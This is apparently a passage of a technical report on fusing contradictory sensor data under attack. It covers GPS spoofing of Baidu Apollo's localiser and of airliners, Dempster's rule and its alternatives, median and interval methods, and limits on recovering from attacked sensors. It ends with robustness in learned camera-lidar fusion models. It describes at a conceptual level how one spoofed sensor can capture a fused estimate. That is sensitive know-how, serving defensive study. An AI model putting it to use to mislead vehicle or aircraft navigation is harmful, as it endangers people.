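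The 97% figure relies on hindsight, because the team chose the parameters that worked best on each of the six drives, and these were different for every drive. The offline figures are closer to what an attacker could expect. The team got them by tuning the attack on four KAIST drives and testing it on the fifth, rotating through all five. A real attacker would have to do this tuning on cars of the same model.

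Some of the team's choices made the attack harder. They used perfect lidar positions for the KAIST data because it lacked the map the lidar locator needed, and they picked local drives on which the filter's estimated uncertainty was unusually low.

A larger reservation is that Shen and colleagues assumed the attacker could already set the GPS receiver's reported position at will, without raising its reported uncertainty, while tracking the moving car to within centimetres. They used recordings and a simulator and did not transmit false signals to a real car. When they tripled the expected positioning errors, success on the Apollo drive fell to 84.3% and 74.2%. The reported rates therefore measure how often fusion fails once an attacker controls the receiver. The chance of success on a road would be lower, because the attacker would first have to capture a moving receiver.

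The results also come from one production system as it stood in 2020. The attack succeeded every time against two other openly available filters, but this adds little evidence because random offsets also drove vehicles using those filters off the road in over 95% of trials. The two filters' normal errors already exceeded a metre.

As a short-term remedy, Shen and colleagues suggest comparing the position estimate with lane markings seen by a camera. At the time, Apollo used lane detection only to calibrate its cameras. The comparison would have to allow for worn markings and deliberate lane changes. Even perfect detection of the attack would leave the car without a reliable position, perhaps in the middle of a highway.

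### False GPS positions in airliners

Spoofing has disrupted navigation on many civil flights. In September 2023, crews flying over northern Iraq began to report that their GPS position had shifted by 60 nautical miles (111 km) and that other navigation systems had then failed. Zee (2023), in *Flights misled over position, navigation failure follows*, collected the first reports for OPSGROUP, a membership organisation for flight crews and operators. There were 20 within days, from airliners and business jets. One aircraft almost entered Iranian airspace without clearance, and a Boeing 777 crew had to ask controllers for the time and their position.

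In most of these cases, crews also reported losing the inertial reference system, which was surprising because inertial units need no outside signal. An Embraer 190 pilot wrote that two inertial systems lost their position and that nothing he tried restored it. Zee described the inertial system as "infected" by the false position.

Honeywell Aerospace, which makes inertial systems, disputed this in *Inertial reference systems and GPS spoofing*. The company states that spoofing in flight does not affect inertial data, and that crews may mistake a disagreement between instruments for an inertial fault.

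Both accounts can be right because "inertial position" can mean either of two outputs of the same unit. Honeywell's equipment supplies a pure inertial position and a hybrid one, which fuses inertial and GPS data. The flight management system, the computer that guides the aircraft along its route, normally uses GPS or the hybrid position.

| Position | How the aircraft calculates it | Under GPS spoofing |
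| --- | --- | --- |
| Pure inertial | From rotation and acceleration since the starting point | Unaffected in flight, but drifts with time |
| Hybrid | Inertial position corrected with GPS | Follows the false position if the filter accepts it |
| Flight management system | Mainly from GPS or the hybrid position, with radio beacons as another source | Can follow the false position |

An OPSGROUP member quoted by Zee explains why manufacturers combine GPS with inertial navigation. Regular GPS updates keep the inertial position accurate, so the aircraft has a good starting point if GPS fails. This works well against jamming, because the updates stop and the inertial system continues from its last good position. Under spoofing, the updates continue, so the same feature lets false GPS data into the inertial system.

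Other accounts support this explanation. *Recommended Best Practices in Case of GNSS Interference* (Mate, 2025) includes Boeing's list of observed effects, one of which is a possible deviation of the hybrid position. OPSGROUP's *GPS Spoofing Crew Guidance* (2024) advises crews to deselect the hybrid mode if their aircraft has one. The pilots' federation IFALPA warns in *GNSS radio frequency interference and signal manipulation* that false satellite data can override more robust sensors.

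Honeywell's defence is also limited to flight, as its wording shows. An inertial system needs a starting position, which an aircraft may take from GPS at the gate. OPSGROUP's *Technical Guide GPS Spoofing* (2024) reports problems with setting up inertial systems in the Beirut area, where spoofing on the ground was common.

### Why a jump of 60 miles was not rejected

A jump of 111 km should fail any reasonable gate, so the Iraqi cases differ from the gradual take-over of Apollo's filter. Zee's source suggests that the aircraft accepted the jump because all its GPS sources agreed. They agreed because they were receiving the same false signals. The receiver's own integrity check also relies on agreement. It leaves out one satellite at a time and looks for a solution that fits the rest much better, so it can expose a single faulty satellite but not a complete set of false signals that are consistent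 with each other.

Boeing's more general account, *GNSS RFI* (Murphy, 2026), notes that several navigation systems compare GPS with other sensors, but that engineers designed these checks for signal failures and how well they work against spoofing has not been quantified. The quality of the checks probably varied between aircraft, which would also explain why some crews kept a usable position and others didn't.

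Honeywell's hybrid system has a gate of this kind. When GPS readings diverge from the expected values, the system rejects them and continues on inertial data alone. In the company's tests, its LASEREF VI unit rejected a false shift of 3 nautical miles over six minutes and a false shift of 60 nautical miles over an hour. Honeywell announced new algorithms that would reject shifts of 0.2 miles and 3 miles over the same periods. The improvement implies that the older software could miss a shift of a mile or two in six minutes, which is large enough to matter near a closed border. These figures are Honeywell's own, and the company says performance may vary with the spoofing and the GPS receiver.

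The reports also describe an indirect form of take-over, in which a false GPS input can make another working sensor unavailable. Some crews lost the bearing and distance signals from ground radio beacons, even though GPS spoofing does not interfere with those signals. Honeywell attributes this to the flight management system, which uses its own position to choose which beacons to tune to. If that position is 60 miles off, the system searches for beacons near the wrong place and may find none.

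The disagreement warnings made diagnosis even harder. When the flight management position followed GPS and the pure inertial position did not, the inertial unit seemed to be wrong, although it was correct. A crew that trusted the two positions that agreed would have chosen the wrong position.

### Clocks and terrain warnings

Many aircraft functions, including the text link to air traffic control, use GPS date and time without any cross-check, according to Murphy. A false date can therefore cause messages on that link to fail even if the aircraft's position is correct.

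The ground proximity warning system compares the aircraft's position and altitude with a stored terrain map and warns the crew to pull up if it predicts a collision. If the GPS position is false, the system may use the map of a mountain when the aircraft is over flat land or sea. A European task force described by Murphy considers the resulting false warnings the most serious cockpit risk from spoofing, because a sudden climb in busy airspace could cause a conflict with other aircraft. *GNSS RFI*, from the air traffic controllers' federation IFATCA, adds that Spain has also found false pull-up warnings under jamming, when the aircraft is very close to the jammer.

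A better navigation filter would not solve these problems by itself. According to OPSGROUP's crew guidance, disconnecting GPS from the flight management system protects only the flight management position and leaves terrain warning and weather radar exposed.

### How many flights are affected

OPSGROUP's technical guide estimates that 41,000 flights experienced spoofing between 15 July and 15 August 2024. The daily average rose from about 300 flights in January to about 1,500 in August. The true figures could be higher because the estimates come from the position data that aircraft broadcast, which does not reveal every case.

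Murphy's more recent data come from monitoring software on 886 Boeing 777s and 787s. Between June 2024 and May 2025, these aircraft made 305,510 flights and recorded a GPS event on 90,532 of them, or about 30%. Simple loss of GPS accounted for 72% of the affected flights, position errors for 19%, and date or time errors for 9%. False data therefore appeared on roughly one in twelve of all flights.

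This rate is well above the one GPS loss per 20 flights in IATA's data. The comparison is rough, because Boeing counted more kinds of symptom. The aircraft are also mostly long-haul, and their routes may take them past conflict zones more often than average. In the airspace controlled from Ankara, the 777s had symptoms on 77% of flights.

Receivers recovered before landing from 94% of GPS losses, 88% of position errors and 77% of date or time errors.

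Spoofing incidents rose by 193% and jamming by 67% between 2023 and 2025, according to IATA figures in Military Aerospace's *Skyband begins production of M100 avionics system for GPS interference detection*. Interference has also become a safety risk beyond the best-known conflict areas, and IATA now lists parts of the North Atlantic, South America, southern Africa and Nigeria among the affected places.

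OPSGROUP found no evidence in 2024 that anyone was deliberately targeting civil aircraft. Nearly all the spoofing came from military units trying to divert drones and guided weapons, and airliners picked up the same signals. The signals were also not the carefully aligned kind that captures a single receiver without a visible jump. The aviation record therefore shows how navigation systems respond to crude false signals on a large scale, but it does not test FusionRipper in the field.

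### Boeing's three-phase response

Mate divides Boeing's programme into three phases, "Contain, Improve, Resilient". Murphy's presentation of August 2026 shows how far the work has progressed.

- Contain covers bulletins for crews, maintenance instructions, monthly calls with airlines and the monitoring software. Most of the initial work is complete, though Boeing continues to revise the bulletins.
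- Improve covers software updates for GPS receivers, terrain warning and hybrid inertial positions. Boeing still lists these as in progress. Mate describes the aim as turning spoofing into a loss of service, so that the aircraft treats false GPS as missing GPS.
- Resilient covers a review of every system that uses GPS, along with new receivers and antennas. The aim is for flights to continue normally through interference.

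A hybrid position, which combines GPS and inertial data, remains usable for a while after GPS is lost, but false GPS may corrupt it. A system that recognises spoofing and drops the signal is therefore better off than one that keeps using it. Crews then have to navigate without satellites, and inertial positioning alone is suitable only for a limited time.

The new receivers will use several satellite constellations on two frequencies each, and some satellite signals will carry authentication. Murphy expects the first standard suitable for certifying them in early 2027. OPSGROUP regards the extra frequencies and constellations as very short-term protection, because spoofers can learn to imitate those signals too.

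## How should a system combine sources that contradict one another?

Suppose a radar measures a vehicle's position as 100 m and a camera measures it as 130 m, each with a standard deviation of 1 m. Inverse-variance weighting gives the readings equal weight and produces an estimate of 115 m with a standard deviation of 0.7 m. The estimate is 15 sensor standard deviations from each reading, so it is inconsistent with both, yet its calculated uncertainty is smaller than either sensor's.

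The formula gives the midpoint because it assumes that both sensors are working. Under normally distributed errors, the penalty for a position grows with the square of its distance from each reading. The midpoint has a penalty of 15² + 15² = 450, while the radar's position has 0² + 30² = 900, so the midpoint always has the lower penalty. If one sensor may be wrong, the vehicle is probably near 100 m or 130 m, and almost certainly not halfway between. Methods for combining contradictory sources differ mainly in how they allow for a false source and how many false sources they can tolerate.

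### Dempster's rule and Zadeh's example

Sensors can also disagree about what an object is. Dempster–Shafer theory, which Arthur Dempster began and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1970s, is a common way to combine such judgements. Each source divides one unit of belief, called mass, among the possible answers. Unlike ordinary probability, mass can go to a set such as "drone or bird" when the source can't tell the two apart. Mass on the full set of answers represents ignorance.

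Dempster's rule multiplies every mass from one source by every mass from the other, and gives each product to whatever answers the two have in common. If they have none, the product counts as conflict. The rule discards the conflict and scales up the rest:

m(X) = (1 / (1 − K)) × the sum of m₁(A) × m₂(B) over all A and B whose overlap is X

where K is the total conflict. Suppose a radar gives drone 0.99 and balloon 0.01, and a thermal camera gives bird 0.99 and balloon 0.01.

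| | Thermal camera: bird 0.99 | Thermal camera: balloon 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Radar: drone 0.99 | 0.9801 (conflict) | 0.0099 (conflict) |
| Radar: balloon 0.01 | 0.0099 (conflict) | 0.0001 (balloon) |

The conflict K is 0.9999, which leaves 0.0001 for "balloon". Dividing by 1 − K raises this to 1, so the rule returns "balloon" with certainty, although each sensor assigned it only 1%.

Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy logic, raised this objection in 1979 with an example of two doctors who disagree about a diagnosis. He pursued it in later articles, including *A Simple View of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence* (1986). The size of the shared mass makes no difference. If both sensors had rated a balloon at one in a million, the rule would still identify the object as a balloon with certainty. *DSmT*, a paper promoting a rival theory, also emphasises this defect.

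This happens because the radar gave "bird" no mass and the thermal camera gave "drone" none, and anything multiplied by zero is zero. If each sensor had shifted just 0.001 of its mass from the answer it rated most likely to the one it excluded, "balloon" would have come out at about 5%. Bayes' rule has the same weakness when it starts from even odds, because it also multiplies.

For a system under attack, this means that any single source can rule out an answer that all the others support by giving it zero. Suppose ten working sensors each give drone 0.99 and balloon 0.01, and one deceived sensor gives bird 0.99 and balloon 0.01. The rule returns "balloon" with certainty, even though the attacker controls only one of the eleven sensors.

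### What the rule's defenders say

Milan Daniel defends the rule in *Several Notes on Belief Combination*, arguing that its result is correct when both sources are reliable and independent. A reliable radar that gives "bird" zero has ruled out a bird, and a reliable thermal camera has ruled out a drone, so a balloon is the only possibility left. If the sources are not fully reliable, the rule's conditions don't hold and nobody should apply it unmodified.

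Daniel also warns against treating repeated evidence as independent. In his example, two military experts watching an aircraft from the same terrace largely duplicate each other, but an expert on the terrace and another at a radar screen several kilometres away can count as independent.

The usual modification discounts each source. A 10% discount multiplies all of a source's masses by 0.9 and adds the remaining 0.1 to "undecided", meaning any of the three answers. The table shows how discounts change the result.

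| Discount | Drone | Bird | Balloon | Undecided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1% for both | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 10% for both | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 10% for radar, 50% for thermal camera | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

Discounting the sources by even 1% removes the absurd result, but equal discounts leave drone and bird tied. The tie is broken in the last row only because someone decided in advance that the thermal camera was less reliable.

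Other defenders blame the way Zadeh set up the problem. R Project's *Zadeh Example*, a worked example by a retired statistician, summarises a 2005 reply by Rolf Haenni that makes this argument, then adds its own version. That version treats each expert as choosing from a separate, shorter list of answers and assumes that at least one of the two experts is right. In the drone case, this gives 0.98 to "drone or bird" and almost nothing to balloon.

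Critics don't accept these repairs. *DSmT* objects that Haenni solved a modified example and left the original unsolved. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* argues that discounting improves the inputs but doesn't fix the rule, which still gives poor results when conflict remains high.

In *A Real Z-box Experiment for Testing Zadeh's Example*, Dezert, Tchamova and Han tested Dempster's rule with an electronic circuit. One sub-circuit sent current through three lights in the proportions 0.9, 0 and 0.1, and the other in the proportions 0, 0.9 and 0.1. With both switched on, the proportions were about 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, which matches averaging and contradicts Dempster's rule. This is weak evidence, because currents in such a circuit add up, and the experiment doesn't show whether evidence should combine the same way.

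Averaging also fails to raise confidence when independent sensors agree. If two sensors each give drone 0.9 and bird 0.1, the average for drone is still 0.9, while Dempster's rule raises it to 0.99. Dezert and colleagues raise a stronger objection to Dempster's rule with another example, in which it returns the first source's opinion unchanged however much the second contradicts it. Here too, the first source has given zero to the answer the second favours.

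The defenders are right that the result follows mathematically if both sources are reliable. But an attacked sensor is unreliable by definition, so a system that expects attacks has no good reason to use the rule without discounting its sources.

### Other places to put the conflict

Researchers have proposed many alternative rules, most of which keep the conflicting mass instead of discarding it. Daniel gives results for several of them using Zadeh's figures, which the drone example also uses.

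| Rule | What it does with the conflict | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dempster | Discards it | Balloon 1 |
| Yager | Moves it to "undecided" | Undecided 0.9999, balloon 0.0001 |
| Dubois–Prade | Moves it to the answers in dispute | Drone or bird 0.9801, drone or balloon 0.0099, bird or balloon 0.0099, balloon 0.0001 |
| Yamada | Divides it as a compromise | Drone 0.4999, bird 0.4999, balloon 0.0003 |

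The Dubois–Prade result is identical to the one from the R Project's reworking of Dempster's rule, so the two camps disagree more about the method than about the right answer. "Drone or bird" is also the most useful result in the table for an operator, because it shows that a balloon is unlikely and leaves open which sensor is right.

*A Novel Method for Pignistic Information Fusion in the View of Z-number* (2025) uses another Zadeh-type example to argue for a new combination rule. No rule of this kind can identify the false source from the two opinions alone, because the figures are symmetrical, and swapping the sensors' roles would only swap "drone" and "bird".

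### A Bayesian model with faulty sensors

A more direct approach is to include the possibility of a fault in the probability model. In the earlier example, where the radar reports 100 m and the camera reports 130 m, the model could assume that each sensor has a 1% chance of being faulty and that a faulty sensor reports a random distance between 0 and 1,000 m.

If both sensors were working, a 30 m disagreement would be practically impossible. The remaining explanations are that only the camera is faulty (49.75%), only the radar is faulty (49.75%) or both are (0.5%). The model therefore gives two narrow peaks, at 100 m and 130 m, with almost no probability between them.

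When the sensors agree, the same model behaves like the ordinary weighted average. The probability that both are working is 99.9% when their readings differ by 3 m, but only 6% when they differ by 7 m. The system therefore doesn't need a separate rule for when to stop averaging.

The tie breaks if the fault rates differ. If the camera is faulty 10% of the time and the radar 1%, the model gives a 91% probability to the radar's 100 m and 8% to the camera's 130 m. These odds come entirely from the fault rates, because the readings don't favour either sensor. If an attacker deceived the radar, the model would therefore give a 91% probability to a false position.

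If a third sensor, a lidar with the radar's accuracy and fault rate, reports 101 m, the probability that the camera is the faulty one rises above 99.9%, assuming independent faults. But if there is also a one-in-a-thousand chance that a single attack has made the radar and lidar report consistent false distances, the probability that both are wrong rises from a negligible level to about 9%. If the chance of such an attack is 1%, that probability rises to about 50%.

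### Medians and intervals

A system can take the median of the readings without knowing how often each source fails. The median of 100, 101 and 130 m is 101 m, and it stays at 101 m if the false reading of 130 m rises to 1,000 m. The mean would rise from about 110 m to about 400 m.

A median needs at least 2f + 1 sources to tolerate f false ones. At least f + 1 sources are then honest, so the false readings are too few to fill the middle position and every position on one side of it. The median therefore lies between the lowest and highest honest readings. This guarantee no longer holds when two of three sources are false. For example, if the readings are 100, 130 and 131 m and only the first is correct, the median is 130 m.

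The attacker can still choose where the median falls between the honest readings. If those are 95 and 105 m, a false third reading can produce any result between them. The median is also less accurate than the mean when nobody is attacking. For three equally good sensors with normally distributed errors, its error is about 16% larger. A plain median also gives a precise radar and a poor camera equal weight.

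Keith Marzullo's interval method, which he developed in the 1980s for synchronising computer clocks, takes each sensor's precision into account. Each sensor reports an interval that is certain to contain the true value if the sensor is working. If at most f of n sensors are false, the method finds the lowest and highest points that lie in at least n − f intervals and returns the range between them. The true value must be in that range because every working sensor's interval contains it.

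If three sensors report 97–103, 98–104 and 127–133 m and at most one is false, the result is 98–103 m. With only the first and third sensors, the intervals don't overlap, so at least one sensor must be wrong. If the method allows for one false sensor, it returns 97–133 m, which covers both intervals but is of little use to a car that has to decide whether to brake.

An attacker can also widen the result. Suppose two honest sensors report 90–100 m and 98–108 m, so the true value is between 98 and 100 m. A false interval of 90–108 m overlaps both, and the method returns 90–108 m, nearly twice the width of either honest interval. This result still contains the true value, but that guarantee fails if a working sensor's interval is too narrow to include the true value, which can happen because real sensor noise has no firm limit.

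### Covariance intersection

Covariance intersection, the conservative rule for sensors whose errors may be correlated, solves a different problem. For one measured quantity, it calculates

1/P = ω/P₁ + (1 − ω)/P₂
x = P × (ωx₁/P₁ + (1 − ω)x₂/P₂)

where x₁ and x₂ are the estimates, P₁ and P₂ are their variances, and ω is a weight between 0 and 1. The weights add up to 1, so the rule never counts shared information twice. In more than one dimension, P₁ and P₂ become matrices and the designer usually chooses ω to make the combined uncertainty as small as possible.

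Suppose a radar has an error of 1 m in range and 10 m sideways, and a camera has an error of 10 m in range and 1 m sideways. Covariance intersection with ω = 0.5 gives a fused error of 1.4 m in each direction, which does not understate the error however the sensors' errors are correlated. Ordinary inverse-variance weighting gives 1.0 m, which is correct only if the errors are independent.

The rule does not help against a false source, because it assumes that each input's stated uncertainty is accurate. For the readings of 100 and 130 m, ω = 0.5 again gives 115 m, now with a standard deviation of 1 m instead of 0.7 m. A related rule, covariance union, assumes that either input may be wrong and enlarges the uncertainty until it covers both, which here gives 115 m with a standard deviation of 15 m. That is a fair description of the conflict, though the most likely positions are still 100 and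 130 m.

### How many attacked sensors can a system survive?

So far, every sensor has measured the same quantity. In a vehicle, different sensors measure different quantities, and the equations of motion connect them over time. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, worked out when such a system can recover its true state. Their model is

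x(t+1) = Ax(t)
y(t) = Cx(t) + e(t)

where x is the state (such as position and speed), A describes how it changes, C describes what the sensors measure, and e is what the attacker adds. The attacker controls a fixed but unknown set of at most s sensors and can add any values to their readings.

Shoukry and Tabuada (2013) state in *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks* that recovery is possible if and only if the system remains observable after removing any 2s sensors. The system remains observable if the remaining readings, collected over time, are enough to determine the state. Fawzi and colleagues state the equivalent condition that any two different states must produce different readings on more than 2s sensors.

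To recover the state when an attacker controls up to s sensors, the system must remain observable after removing any 2s sensors. Otherwise, two states could produce readings that differ on only 2s sensors. If the first state is true, the attacker can change half of those readings to match the second state. If the second state is true, the attacker can change the other half to match the first. Every reading is the same in both cases, so no algorithm can tell them apart. By similar reasoning, merely detecting an attack requires only that the system remain observable after removing any s sensors.

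If all the sensors measure one constant quantity, the condition reduces to requiring 2s + 1 sensors, the same number the median needs. Two sensors can therefore reveal one false reading but can't correct it. The same limit applies to any two sources that contradict each other, including a picture and its caption. Prior knowledge, such as a known fault rate, can justify favouring one source, but only to the extent that it still holds under attack.

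Whether a system can tolerate an attack depends on what its sensors measure as well as how many it has. Consider a car with two position sensors and a speed sensor. To withstand an attack on one sensor, it must be able to determine its position and speed from any one of the three alone. A position sensor is enough, because successive positions also reveal the speed, but a speed sensor can't show where the car started. Replacing the speed sensor with a third position sensor would solve the problem. Baidu Apollo's localiser similarly lacked a third source of position to settle disagreements between GPS and the lidar locator.

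Fawzi and colleagues prove that no system can recover from attacks on half or more of its sensors. They also prove that recovery from attacks on any smaller number is possible for almost all combinations of A, the matrix describing the system's dynamics, and C, the matrix describing what its sensors measure. The second result gives engineers little assurance, because "almost all" refers to matrices with arbitrary entries, and the matrices for real sensors often contain exact zeros. For example, a speed sensor has a zero entry for position.

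They also show that a controller can't avoid the limit by skipping the state estimate. In their model, if any controller can stabilise the system from the attacked readings, those readings are also enough to recover the state.

Finding the attacked sensors can be slow even when the condition holds. The best method searches for the smallest set of attacked sensors that explains all the readings, and the time this takes can grow exponentially with the number of sensors. Fawzi and colleagues replace this search with an easier optimisation problem, which may correct fewer attacks. Shoukry and Tabuada developed algorithms that cut computing time by about a factor of ten in simulations.

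The theorem also assumes that unattacked sensors are exact. With real noise, an attacker can hide small offsets inside the normal errors, so a system that meets the 2s condition can limit the damage but can't recover the state perfectly.

### The dispute over "sensor contention"

In an August 2025 post, Elon Musk claimed that radar and lidar make self-driving cars less safe. According to Teslarati, a Tesla news site, he was replying to Uber's chief executive, who favoured using cameras, radar and lidar together. Electrek's *Elon Musk is lying about Tesla's self-driving* (2025) reproduces the post, in which Musk asked, "If lidars/radars disagree with cameras, which one wins?" He called the problem "sensor contention" and said, without giving figures, that Tesla had turned off its radars to increase safety.

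Suppose a car has two kinds of sensor. Each misses 1% of obstacles and reports a non-existent obstacle in 1% of clear scenes, and their errors are independent.

| Rule | Unnecessary braking | Missed obstacles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One sensor | 1% | 1% |
| Two sensors, brake if either reports an obstacle | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Two sensors, brake only if both do | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Three sensors, brake if any does | 2.97% | 0.0001% |
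| Three sensors, brake if at least two do | 0.03% | 0.03% |

With two sensors, a designer can reduce missed obstacles or false alarms only by nearly doubling the other. If the car brakes whenever either sensor reports an obstacle, adding a second sensor with many false alarms could make it less safe, because unnecessary braking can itself cause a collision. Following the majority of three sensors reduces both kinds of error by a factor of more than 30.

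However, Musk's conclusion doesn't follow in general. Removing the radar removes the disagreement but not the camera's errors. If the camera wrongly shows a clear road, there is no radar reading to contradict it. An attacker who can spoof cameras also has an easier task, because a car with only one kind of sensor fails even the test for detecting an attack on that kind. Overlapping camera views can reveal a fault in one lens, but conditions such as glare and fog can affect all the cameras at once.

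Musk's earlier comments were narrower. Electrek's editor, Fred Lambert, published private messages from May 2021, when Tesla was removing its radars. In them, Musk said radar was adding more noise than information, but also that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone. He said no such radar existed, which Lambert disputes. A poor sensor can make a fused estimate worse, but mainly when the system gives it too much weight.

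Amir Husain, an AI entrepreneur quoted by Electrek, replied that every sensor has errors and that fusion reduces them. This is true of random noise, but it doesn't answer Musk's question, because the same averaging produced the position of 115 m, which was consistent with neither sensor's reading.

Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), a trade magazine, gave a better answer four years before Musk's post. If two signals disagree, the car can't assume that either is correct and must return control to the driver, so other developers use at least three different signals and act when two agree. Waymo uses cameras, radar and lidar. Before Musk's post, its vice-president of onboard engineering, Srikanth Thirumalai, defended radar and lidar as important to safety "under all conditions" (Mathews, 2025, *Waymo experimenting with a generative AI frontier model*).

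Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, keeps the sensors apart for longer. Its *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) describes two completely separate self-driving systems. One uses cameras and the other uses radar and lidar, and each has to detect everything relevant to driving, according to the trade publication Electronics360. As with late fusion, disagreements between the two remain visible.

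Two systems that disagree can't outvote each other, and even three may give three different answers, such as turn left, turn right and go straight. Mobileye therefore proposes giving three systems different roles. A primary system suggests a path, a guardian checks whether it is valid, and a fallback supplies another path if the guardian rejects the first. The final decision is wrong only if at least two of the three fail. If each fails with probability ε, independently of the others, the combined failure rate is at most 3ε² − 2ε³, the same as for a majority vote. For ε = 0.001, that is about 3 in a million.

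Mobileye states the independence condition explicitly, and an attacker will try to break it. If one cause, such as dense fog or a coordinated attack, makes two of the three systems fail together once in 10,000 cases, the failure rate becomes more than 30 times higher. Some information also comes from only one kind of sensor. For example, only a camera can read the colour of a traffic light, so radar and lidar can't outvote a spoofed camera, no matter how many the car has.

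## How does a learned fusion model divide its trust among sensors?

With inverse-variance weighting, an engineer can calculate how much each sensor counts. In a learned fusion model, a neural network trained to combine data from several types of sensor, training determines how much the model relies on each one. Training adjusts millions of parameters until the outputs match labelled examples, but the usual objective doesn't specify how much the output should depend on each sensor. Here, a model's trust in a sensor means how much its output changes when that sensor's input changes.

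### How networks combine features

Most models first encode each sensor's data separately into features. Suppose c and l are the camera and lidar features for the same place. The table shows three common ways to merge them.

| Method | What the network computes | What sets each sensor's weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Concatenation | W₁c + W₂l | The matrices W₁ and W₂, which stay the same after training |
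| Gating | g × c + (1 − g) × l | A small network that calculates g, between 0 and 1, from the current input |
| Cross-attention | The sum of αᵢvᵢ over many features vᵢ | How well each feature matches a query |

Concatenation joins the two sets of features into one list, and the next layer takes weighted sums of its entries. The weights are the same in fog and in sunshine, although a sensor that produces weak features will contribute less.

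In cross-attention, a query might represent a candidate object at some position. The network scores how well each sensor feature matches the query, then converts the scores into weights α that add up to 1. If a model takes its queries from one sensor, an object that sensor misses may never get a query.

All three methods have to match camera features with lidar features. Many driving models do this with a shared top-down map, called a bird's-eye-view grid.

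### From camera and lidar input to a box

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *BEVFusion*, describe a widely used model of this kind. It takes images from six cameras and points from a 32-beam lidar. For a car parked 20 m ahead, it works as follows:

1. An image network turns each camera picture into a grid of 32 × 88 cells, each holding a list of features.
2. A camera does not measure depth, so the network estimates it. For each cell, it assigns a probability to each of 118 distances between 1 and 60 m, then spreads the cell's features along the line of sight in those proportions. If it gives 70% to 20 m, most of the evidence for the car lands in the right place.
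3. This produces about 2 million feature points (6 × 32 × 88 × 118). The model adds up all the points that fall in the same square of ground, for example 0.4 m across, and drops their height.
4. A separate network encodes the lidar points and flattens them onto the same map. Lidar measures distance directly, so this step needs no depth estimate.
5. The model concatenates the two maps. A few convolutional layers, which combine each square with its neighbours, then correct for small misalignments caused by poor depth estimates.
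6. One output layer produces a heat map for each object class, and a peak in the "car" map marks the car's centre. Other layers estimate its size, rotation and speed, which completes the box.

An older approach attached camera features to individual lidar points. According to Liu and colleagues, with a 32-beam lidar this discards more than 95% of the camera features because they don't coincide with a point.

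On nuScenes, a public driving dataset, BEVFusion reached a mean average precision (mAP, a detection score from 0 to 1) of 0.702. The lidar-only model CenterPoint scored 0.603 and the camera-only BEVFormer 0.445. The fused model benefits from having both sensors, but no single number inside it measures how much it relies on either one, because that reliance depends on the depth estimates, both encoders and every layer after the merge.

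### Why clean data leaves the division open

A much smaller model shows the problem. Suppose two sensors both report the same quantity z without error, and the model's output is

a × (sensor 1) + (1 − a) × (sensor 2)

If a model estimates a quantity by giving weight a to one sensor's reading and 1 − a to the other's, then on clean data, where both sensors read the true value z, its estimate is az + (1 − a)z = z for every value of a. A model that ignores the second sensor therefore fits clean training data exactly as well as one that uses both equally, so the training error can't be used to tell them apart.

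The difference appears when one sensor fails. Noise of variance σ² on sensor 1 adds a²σ² to the squared error, and the same noise on sensor 2 adds (1 − a)²σ². As a rises from 0 to 1, the first term grows and the second shrinks, so the worst-case added error is smallest at a = 1/2, where the two terms are equal.

| a | Added error, noise on sensor 1 | Added error, noise on sensor 2 | Worst case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
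| 0.5 | 0.25σ² | 0.25σ² | 0.25σ² |
| 0.9 | 0.81σ² | 0.01σ² | 0.81σ² |
| 1 | σ² | 0 | σ² |

If the data doesn't determine a, details of the training do. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the error. Here both weights have the same effect, so they always change by the same amount. If they start at 0.6 and 0, each rises by 0.2, to 0.8 and 0.2. The units of the readings also affect the result. If the software stores sensor 1's readings in units that make them three times larger, and both weights start at zero, sensor 1 ends up with 90% of the influence.

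Real training data contains sensor noise, which favours one value of a. Minimising the average error then gives the inverse-variance weights, which put 94% on the radar in the earlier radar-camera example. Training on normal data therefore either leaves the division of trust to chance or bases it on each sensor's accuracy in normal conditions, and neither limits the damage when the favoured sensor fails.

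### Kim and Ghosh's linear model

Kim and Ghosh (2019), in *On Single Source Robustness in Deep Fusion Models*, proved this for a more general linear model, in which each sensor also has private information that the other lacks. The quantity to predict is

y = β₁z₁ + β₂z₂ + β₃z₃

Only sensor 1 measures z₁ (say, colour), only sensor 2 measures z₂ (say, depth), and both measure z₃. The model has to give z₁ and z₂ their true weights, but it can split β₃ into any g₁ + g₂ = β₃ without error on clean data. If noise of variance σ² then affects everything one sensor measures, the worst case is

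σ² × max(β₁² + g₁², β₂² + g₂²)

Splitting the shared weight equally is best only if the two sensors' private information matters equally. With β₁ = 1, β₂ = 2 and β₃ = 3, an equal split of 1.5 and 1.5 gives a worst case of 6.25σ², whereas giving 2 to sensor 1 and 1 to sensor 2 reduces it to 5σ². The model already depends more on sensor 2 for information it can't get elsewhere, so it should take more of the shared information from sensor 1. If β₂ rises to 4, sensor 1 should supply all of the shared information, and the worst case is still 16σ².

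In this model, adding noise to both sensors at once during training always produces the equal split, so Kim and Ghosh argue for corrupting one sensor at a time.

Their appendix also considers a deliberate attack on a linear classifier and concludes that ordinary adversarial training, which trains the model on attacked examples, can be enough if the private parts are roughly balanced. An attacker who shifts both sensors by ε moves the simple model's output by aε + (1 − a)ε = ε, whatever the value of a. Such training may therefore find the best split, but it does not favor it over other splits. *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, a later paper on such attacks, points out that they did not test the adversarial case experimentally.

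### Their training loss and fusion layer

For deep networks, Kim and Ghosh proposed a loss that counts only the most damaging single-sensor corruption:

loss = max over i of L(y, output with noise on sensor i only)

where L is the usual error measure. Their algorithm alternates between clean and corrupted batches. For a corrupted batch, it adds noise to each sensor in turn, finds which case gives the larger error, and updates the network on that case.

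They also replaced the fusion layer in AVOD, a camera-lidar car detector. AVOD averages the two sets of features channel by channel, so camera channel 7 can mix only with lidar channel 7. The new layer learns which channels to combine, and a penalty keeps the number of combinations small.

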